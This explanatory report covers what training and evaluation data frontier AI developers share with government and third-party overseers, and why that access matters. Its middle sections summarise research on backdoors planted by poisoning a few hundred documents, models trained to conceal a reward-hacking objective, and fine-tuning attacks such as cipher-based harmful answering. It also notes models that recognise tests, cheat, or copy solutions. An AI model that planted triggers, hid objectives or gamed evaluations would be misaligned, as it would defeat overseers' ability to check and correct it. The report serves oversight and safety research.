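# Training data, evaluation data and the conflicting incentives of AI developers and governments

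## What data goes into a frontier model, and who can see it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are usually called developers. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts step by step during training. Training data is everything the model learns from during training, including text, images and other media, people's ratings of its answers, and the tasks and rewards that the developer sets it later on. Evaluation data consists of the questions and tasks used to test a model, their answers or scoring rules, and the records of how the model performed.

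Access to a model is separate from access to its training data and internal test results. Anyone with a chatbot account can query a frontier model without seeing either, and an inspector could in principle search a whole training set without ever prompting the model.

Most of what governments and the public know about these models comes from developers' statements, for example that a model gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon, or that its safeguards withstood attack. Oversight is the ability to check such claims and to act on the result, and a body may well be able to do only one of these.

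### The bodies that check

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It is part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards and measurement agency. NIST's web page for the centre now uses the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, probably because of a presidential order of September 2026. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, under the order federal agencies are to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its duties also include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it is partly an advocate for the industry it tests.

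The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done similar work since November 2023. By the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated over 30 models and had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the results from two years of testing.

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, describes the Office as having exclusive power to oversee and enforce the Act's duties on those models. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, test by agreement with the developers.

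Then there are third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither developer nor government. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as the main specialised private ones. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own, and it has also reviewed a developer's risk report. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Irregular on cyberattacks and security. These groups can check some claims, but they have no power to stop a release, and the developer has a good deal of influence over when they test, what they test and what they may publish. (Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or other organisations that might carry out the audits it proposes. They know current practice at first hand and would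 also benefit from more of it.)

### One model, from collection to release

To build a model, a developer first collects web pages, books, computer code and other text, and buys some of this material. It also pays contractors to write more and has existing models generate "synthetic" text. It then removes duplicates and junk and may filter out hazardous subjects. Besides the text itself, the developer ends up with records of the rules for what to include, the proportions of each category and language, the split between real and synthetic material, and estimates of how much dual-use text (such as virology, which serves both medicine and weapons) got past the filters.

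Only the developer sees most of the data that goes into a frontier model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a company could tell an evaluator about training data into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. Minimal disclosure covers the topics and sources that were excluded, the dual-use topics that were kept, the subjects of later fine-tuning and safety training, and the model specification, a document that sets out how the developer intends the model to behave. The paper found no frontier company that appears to have disclosed more than this. Outsiders can study questions about training data more freely on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026 the UK's AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective,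 but that the effect may not last once someone trains the model further.

The next stage is pre-training. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments, and logs of the computing power used. An outsider with a series of checkpoints could watch an ability emerge. In 2024, though, Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers often had no access to base models.

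Post-training turns the base model into a product. The developer trains it on example conversations, has people compare pairs of answers, and steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, needs its own collection of harmful prompts. Developers can also keep a "helpful-only" variant without the safety training. Government testers have access to some models that the public does not. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so CAISI can find out what a model would do if its refusals failed. However, Charnock and colleagues place the safety datasets among the disclosures that would go beyond current practice.

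Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, but its data consists of tasks, graders and transcripts, with hardly any ordinary documents. The model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the higher-scoring kind of attempt more likely. This data shapes what the model tries to achieve, because the model learns to do whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developer intended. The detailed list of possible disclosures in Charnock and colleagues has no separate entry for these tasks and rewards.

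A reinforcement-learning task looks just like a test question, and the same item can serve as either. It is training data if the developer uses the score to adjust the model's weights, and evaluation data if the developer only records the score. An evaluation item that is later used for training is no longer a fair test, a problem called contamination.

Testing begins well before training ends. The developer's own evaluations produce test sets, prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of the model's outputs, all of which Brundage and colleagues list among the things a company could open to an auditor. Outside testers usually bring their own questions, so evaluation data, unlike training data, has several owners. Developers can share very little with these testers. Charnock and colleagues mention that, after one METR evaluation, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's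 internal results. That is of some use, but METR had to take OpenAI's word because it had not seen those results. Outside testers also have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers may use a finished model internally before announcing it, and they may never release some models. Internal use generates logs, incident reports and records of who may run the model and with which safeguards. The public doesn't routinely see any of these records, and most third-party evaluations focus on the model itself. Governments see a little more, at least of the models. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that developers had not released.

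The public can first query the model at release, when it can also read the system card, the developer's report on the model's properties and risks. System cards vary a great deal. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Public use then creates more data, a record of what people ask and what the model answers, which also stays with the developer. None of the six companies that Harrington and Vermeulen examined in 2024 shared information about usage trends.

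### Four kinds of access

The standard terms for what an outsider may examine come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category. One example of each kind of access shows what it makes possible, though how much each improves an audit in practice is partly an open question.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. The evaluator can then test whether the model will write a working exploit for a particular software flaw when asked, which nobody can determine from the system card alone. One success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a different prompt might have worked.

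Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output. Suppose the worry is a dangerous answer that the model gives only rarely. An evaluator who asks 300 times and never sees it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 1%, and a 1% rate would mean a great many dangerous answers from a product with millions of users. With the probabilities in hand the evaluator need not wait for the answer to turn up. Multiplying the model's probability for each token, given the tokens before it, yields the probability of the whole answer:

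P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

where every factor also depends on the prompt. This covers one exact wording, and the same dangerous content could come in many others, so it sharpens the estimate without completing it.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the whole model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by checking whether the model treats conservative and liberal users differently. Outputs and their probabilities cover only the conversations the evaluator thought to try. With the activations, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not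 represent the difference and so cannot act on it, which is stronger evidence than any number of harmless transcripts. Still, the classifier may have been too weak, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect.

Suppose that the classifier succeeds and the model does flatter its users. The model may have picked up the habit from web text, or the people who rated its answers may have rewarded agreement. The weights contain the result of training but no readable record of what caused it. To find the cause, the evaluator needs outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, logs, documents and staff. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor with white-box access can typically view the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the training data.

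Each level of model access, from black-box to grey-box to white-box, includes the one before it. Outside-the-box access is separate and cannot replace the other three, because an evaluator who has the full dataset but can only send prompts may miss a hidden trigger in the model.

Researchers define the terms for levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model (to train it further on chosen examples) as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues count most fine-tuning as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues count custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Brundage and colleagues also list training data under white-box access in their glossary but under outside-the-box access in their table. A developer's statement that it gave "white-box access" therefore means little unless the developer lists what it provided.

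### What each side lacks

NTIA, another agency of the US Commerce Department, had already reported in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that respondents to its consultation named the lack of access to system components, including data, as one of the chief barriers to accountability. Later that year Harrington and Vermeulen found that leading developers gave researchers no access to training data, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

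Outside evaluators have gained some access since then, but mostly to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have let UK AISI and CAISI examine several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, and have shared details of how the classifiers work and where they had failed. In a few pilots, evaluators have read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Access to training data has hardly changed. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive it, and said the same of model internals and even basic documentation of training. In the same month, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tested a closed model with white-box access. Both papers depend largely on what companies and evaluators have made public, and the contracts are usually confidential,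 so somebody may have seen more than has been published. A large difference would be surprising, since several of the papers' authors work for the evaluators in question.

While overseers lack information that developers hold, developers also lack information that overseers hold. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs a grader who can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and much of the knowledge this requires is classified. So is much of the intelligence about which hostile groups are trying to do what, and how far along they are. Without this information, a developer may test for the wrong danger or approve an answer whose importance nobody on its staff can recognise.

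CAISI's agreements partly meet this need by allowing tests in classified environments and letting experts from across the government take part. But in a joint test, the developer would rather not hand over its model, and the government cannot hand over its questions. In March 2026, NIST (2026) announced a research collaboration on evaluations that would satisfy both AI developers and the owners of sensitive data. The work is intended to lead to voluntary standards.

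## What can training data show that tests of the finished model cannot?

Testing a model is the best way for an overseer to find out what it can do today. But test results often don't show where the training material came from, whether it contained hazardous knowledge, whether anyone tampered with it, or what behavior the rewards encouraged.

### Origin and lawful use

Suppose two developers train identical models on the same novel. One bought a licence, and the other took the file from a pirate site. Training adjusts the weights in the same way, so both models give the same answers. An overseer could not learn from testing them which developer had the right to use the book. That depends on how each developer got the file and on what terms, and the evidence is in purchase records, licences and web crawler logs. The same applies to personal data that people provided for some other purpose.

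Tests are somewhat better at showing whether a particular text was in the training data at all. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, it very probably trained on a copy. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) recommends a more deliberate version of this test, in which the owner of a document embeds a "canary token" in it, a unique identifier that should appear nowhere else. If a model can complete the identifier, the document was almost certainly in its training data. If it can't, the owner has learned little, because models do not memorise all of their training data and the developer may have removed the identifier. Searching the training set for the identifier would give a much more direct answer.

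Records of where data came from can also have gaps. Data passes from the people who write it through aggregators, contractors and vendors, so the developer may not know where a file originated. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that anyone can copy data at almost no cost and move it on a hard drive. Synthetic text makes record-keeping harder because a useful record must also identify the model that wrote the text, which may have been a version without safety training. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers above some threshold disclose their pre-training and fine-tuning datasets to a third-party evaluator.

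### Hazardous knowledge

A model that fails a test on dangerous biology may never have learned the material, or post-training may have suppressed what it learned in pre-training. Both kinds of model can get the same score, but the difference matters a great deal if someone trains the model further, which anyone can do once the weights are public or stolen.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on unfiltered text with models trained on a filtered version. The team trained each model from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. To build the filter, they compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strict version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pre-training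 set and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end. A milder version used a classifier to separate hazardous text from ordinary biology among the flagged documents in the smaller set, and removed only 4.96% of that set. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, a post-training technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, to models trained on unfiltered data. On ordinary tests, the filtered models and the circuit-broken ones did about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better at suppressing answers to multiple-choice questions, while filtering was slightly better when the model did not see the options side by side. Neither method harmed general knowledge much.

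The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the new text was harmless Wikipedia articles. The same articles left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. These models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens of the very kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times what the post-training defences could take. An overseer who had only the first set of results would have had no reason to trust one model more than the other, whereas a record of what the developer removed would have supplied one. (An overseer who could retrain the model would have found out too, but that takes more than the ability to send prompts.)

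The models were small by frontier standards and had no chat training, and the questions tested fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The test also needed repair, because a model could have scored 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers. Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt, where a search tool could put it. Evidence about training data therefore supports the claim that a model did not learn hazardous information, but not the broader claim that the model cannot help with hazardous tasks.

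Filtering may have an even stronger effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger models. This is encouraging, but frontier models are far bigger. It is also unclear whether the result carries over to models of proteins and genomes, whose developers already rely on filtering. For example, the training data of Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out the viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

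By August 2025, several frontier developers had said that they filter harmful content out of their pre-training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they checked the result. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer's filter is like the one in the study or much weaker.

### Tampering

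Much of a model's pre-training data comes from the public web, where strangers can edit or publish pages. Someone could plant a backdoor this way, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because the testers have no reason to include the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many corrupted documents an attacker needs to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data of each. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. One hundred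 documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text.

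The number of corrupted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where the team planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

None of this shows that anyone has planted a backdoor in a frontier model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the study did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. An overseer with the training data could still find a trigger, because it appears in the corrupted documents next to the behaviour it sets off, while a tester with only the finished model would have to guess it.

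### What the rewards encouraged

Filtering seems to work much less well on habits than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from pre-training data, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate. They guess that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular document. An investigator often has to look at the rewards used in training to explain a habit.

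OpenAI had a harmless case of this in 2026. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their answers, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Usage statistics narrowed down the source. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses.

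OpenAI then compared the rewards for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for answers to the same problem that didn't. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the reward for the Nerdy personality, which was meant to encourage a certain style, favoured answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked.

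An outsider with enough of ChatGPT's answers might have guessed this much, but the next model would have been harder to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the faulty reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it immediately noticed the same habit of mentioning goblins. An evaluator who had only GPT-5.5 could have measured the habit precisely but would have had nothing to connect it to, because the cause was a reward for the Nerdy personality, which GPT-5.5 never had.

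In this case the developer investigated itself, and the habit was easy to count. If a reward favoured hiding mistakes from the user, an investigator could not find the problem by searching for a keyword. They would have to read the grader's instructions, compare high-scoring attempts with low-scoring ones, and judge what the high-scoring ones had in common.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of investigation in an experiment. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grader, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the successful teams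 had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

This auditing game is some evidence for giving auditors training data, but the teams that got the data also got the weights, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. Only one team had to work from queries alone, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. A cleaner design would give some teams the data without the weights and others the reverse.

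*AuditBench* covers part of the second case. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated the models and could chat with them and use one additional tool at a time. None of the tools gave it the training data. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write a varied batch of openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals slightly improved results on the easier models and slightly worsened them on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

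This casts some doubt on whether the weights alone explain the teams' success in 2025, although human experts may get more out of a model's internals than the small agent in *AuditBench* did. Some of the black-box tools also worked by recovering traces of the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the tool made this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent used this as a clue.

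On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had trained the behaviour into those models with 6,000 example conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Someone who could read the conversations would probably have needed only a few minutes to identify the behaviour, though real training data is rarely so concentrated.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes closest to a separate test of the data. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and a customer can misuse this to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers collected eight such attacks, all of which got past ordinary content filters, and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. An AI agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score.

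| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard safety benchmark | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Individual examples from the training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| All three of the above | 35.6% | 0.849 |
| The fullest set of tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The ranking score is the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen attack as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless job, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It is steadier than the detection rate, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means a single false alarm, and small changes can shift the detection rate a lot. When one tool was removed from the fullest set, it detected only 4.2% of attacks. On both measures, though, the training data alone was more useful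 than either kind of model test alone.

The data was useful mainly because the agent could learn from it what to ask. In one attack, the customer had taught the model to answer harmful questions written in a cipher. Its answers to plain English looked safe, so a benchmark written in plain English had little chance of finding the problem. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model a harmful question. The original gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned model answered the question.

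Egler and colleagues also tested an attack that reading the data hardly helped to detect. The training examples were number sequences generated by a misaligned model. They look harmless, but a second model trained on them can pick up the misalignment. The agent detected this attack least often. A record of which model generated the numbers would probably have revealed more than the numbers themselves.

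### Too much to read?

One objection to inspecting training data is that overseers might as well put their effort into better tests. A modern pre-training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, far more than any team of inspectors could read. On this view, the public also has no stake in what a model was trained on, only in what it does.

Overseers care about what a model will do later, including after a trigger phrase or further training, but a test covers only the conditions that the tester created. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation is not enough and that auditors should also see training processes. Training data is still no substitute for tests, and it sometimes misleads. One of the attacks in the fine-tuning study used examples of insecure computer code, which can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, and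 few people would have predicted that from reading the code. Harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

As for size, it depends on what the inspector is looking for. A random sample is enough to estimate what the data mostly consists of. If 8.42% of the documents are about a sensitive area of biology, a sample of 1,000 will usually give a figure within about two percentage points of that. Rare documents are another matter. If *k* of the *N* documents in a dataset are corrupt, the chance of drawing at least one in a random sample of *n* is approximately

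P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

If 250 of 500 million documents are corrupt, an inspector who samples 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of seeing one. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would need to read about six million, and would still have to recognise the document as corrupt. Sampling can therefore show that about a tenth of the data is scientific text, for example, but it cannot show that nobody has tampered with the data.

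Software can search an entire training dataset. The keyword search and classifier in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half to process the whole dataset on 80 specialised chips. A frontier developer has more text, but the same filter should take an even smaller share of its training computation, because that computation grows with the size of the model as well as the amount of text. A full search can establish that a given phrase, book or canary token is in the data, and it can find contamination by test questions. But it can miss paraphrases, ciphers and unfamiliar hazards, because its results depend on what the inspector thought to look for.

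Summaries need less advance knowledge. In the fine-tuning study, one tool split the dataset into chunks, had a model summarise each chunk, and had another model summarise the summaries. This let the agent catch an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, which it had tended to miss when it looked at a few examples. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pre-training sets, so it is unclear whether a summary of summaries would preserve a trace of 250 documents among hundreds of millions.

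Provenance records also reduce an inspector's work, because the inspector can assess a source once instead of assessing each of its documents. A licence covers a whole archive, and a list of publicly editable websites shows where tampering is most likely. But a record of origin does not show whether a respectable source contains a hazardous paper, and its accuracy depends on the people who filled it in.

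Reward logs may be the most practical place to start. A single grader can score a huge number of attempts, so an inspector who reads its instructions learns something about all of them. The logs can then show which kinds of answer scored higher, as they did for the goblins, but not how far a habit will spread beyond the tasks where the developer rewarded it. To find that out, someone has to test the model or train another one without the suspect reward.

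All of these methods assume that the inspector has the data the developer used. A company could easily hide an embarrassing archive or a batch of synthetic text. An inspector could compare the size of the dataset with the training logs, but this would expose only a large omission, not 250 missing documents. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of auditing that could rule out serious deception by the company, but they judge that it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

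## Why are good test questions scarce, and who should hold them?

Overseers who cannot inspect training data have to rely on tests, which become less useful over time. Questions leak into training data, models improve until nearly all of them get top marks, and some models learn to recognise when they are being tested. New questions are expensive to write, and whoever holds them may have a stake in the results.

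### How a test wears out

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can really answer 60% of questions of this kind. Twenty of the questions were on a website, with their answers, and the developer trained the model on that website. The model now always gets those 20 right. It gets 60% of the other 80 right, so its score is

20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68

More generally, if a fraction *c* of the questions leaked and the model's true ability is *a*, the measured score is

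S = c + (1 − c) × a

If a fraction *c* of the test questions leaks into the training data, and a model with true ability *a* answers all the leaked questions correctly, its score is too high by *c* × (1 − *a*). A leak therefore helps weak models more than strong ones. If 20% of the questions leak, a model with a true ability of 60% would score 68%, while a model with a true ability of 90% would gain only two points. Contamination can also change the order of models, since the model that scored 68% would beat an uncontaminated model whose true ability is 65%. Anyone who knew *c* could calculate a model's true ability from its score, but *c* depends on what is in the training data.

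Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, which was for a while the standard test of AI coding. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in public software projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes a set of hidden checks. The bug reports and the original fixes were already on the web. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Google's model sometimes needed only the problem's ID number. OpenAI did not say what share of the problems had leaked, so nobody can correct the scores with the formula above.

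For the same audit, OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some of the hidden checks required a function name that the problem never mentioned. If those 82 of the test's 500 problems can't be solved without memorized answers, a model that hasn't memorized any can score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The test had almost no room left to measure progress, and a model could gain the last few points most easily by remembering the answers.

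OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore be passing some of the broken tasks, which is possible because some checks were loose enough to accept an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

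Even a sound test that never leaks stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in late 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of them. By the summer of 2026, one of Anthropic's models had reached 90%, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by one of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. This is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score gives some reassurance, but a score near the top shows only that the model is at least as capable as the test can measure.

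Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models have begun to cheat more and to work out when they are under evaluation. A model that knows it is being tested might follow rules it would otherwise break, or do worse than it can, so evaluators have to guess how it would behave in ordinary use. Leaked questions probably make this worse, since a model that can recite a problem from its ID number can presumably recognise it as a test. New questions only partly help, because a model may also notice an artificial setting or a familiar style of question. This is one reason some researchers want white-box access, which would let them look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test.

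### Private questions on somebody else's computers

The usual defence against contamination is a private test set, which the evaluator never publishes. If the model in the example scores 68 on the public questions and 60 on private ones of equal difficulty, the gap suggests a leak. But the private set has to be fairly large. With 50 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

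A private test set also stops being private once someone uses it. Most frontier models run on computers that the developer controls, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. The evaluator can withhold the answers, but the developer can save the questions and pay experts to solve them. A contract can forbid this, but an evaluator who sees only the model's replies cannot tell whether the developer has complied.

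OpenAI had most of the answers to FrontierMath as well. In December 2024 it announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the test, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had paid for the test, and that Epoch AI, the research organisation that built it, could not say so until the day of the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding either.

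Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see their solutions. For a "holdout" set of 50, it would receive the problems without the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the problems, according to Epoch's reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contributor's complaint on the forum LessWrong.

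None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the company had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before a test on the holdout set. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would have even the holdout questions in advance. He had a point, although solving 50 problems this difficult would take the company some effort. A developer can also benefit from a problem set without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model.

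Epoch later used a stricter procedure for a Google system. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the hardest FrontierMath problems and collected the answers themselves, while the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. This procedure is better than sending the developer a file of questions, but Epoch presumably still had to trust that nobody looked at the records afterwards.

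Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, has no fixed set of questions to protect. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and concluded that some developers could prepare quite well for them, even though the steady supply of new questions should make that hard.

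A developer that runs its model on its own computers receives every question visitors ask the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can only use public data or ask Arena for 20% of the relevant records. Large companies also tested more unreleased versions, and Arena showed their models more often. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old questions are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word the next month.

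To find out how useful this data was, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small model, each with a different share of Arena data in its training data. They compared the copies with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult questions from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on the Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
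| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at Arena's kind of question without getting better at the exam. Arena replied that the experiment provided no evidence about its actual ratings, because it used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. That is a fair criticism of the exact figures, but according to Singh and colleagues, results on those 500 questions agree very closely with Arena's own rankings, so the data probably gives some advantage there too.

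The two sides also disagreed about private testing. Meta tested 27 unreleased versions before it launched Llama 4, and a company that tests many versions can release whichever scores best, which will be partly due to luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. The paper's simulations suggest a larger gain, but they are inconsistent (100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another). Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the effect fades as new votes come in. Most of the paper's lead authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises, so they had a stake in the dispute, as Arena did.

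Arena has since dealt with part of this. LMArena's September 2025 policy lets every developer test several versions, and treats a score from before the release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Under the policy, Arena also shares conversations from these private tests with the developers to help them improve their models. A developer that submits many models therefore still sees more of the test than one that submits few.

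### The price of new questions

When a test is no longer useful, somebody has to pay for a new one. Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems hard enough for a professional to work on. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews in all. A later audit assigned at least six engineers to each problem and found serious flaws that the reviewers had missed.

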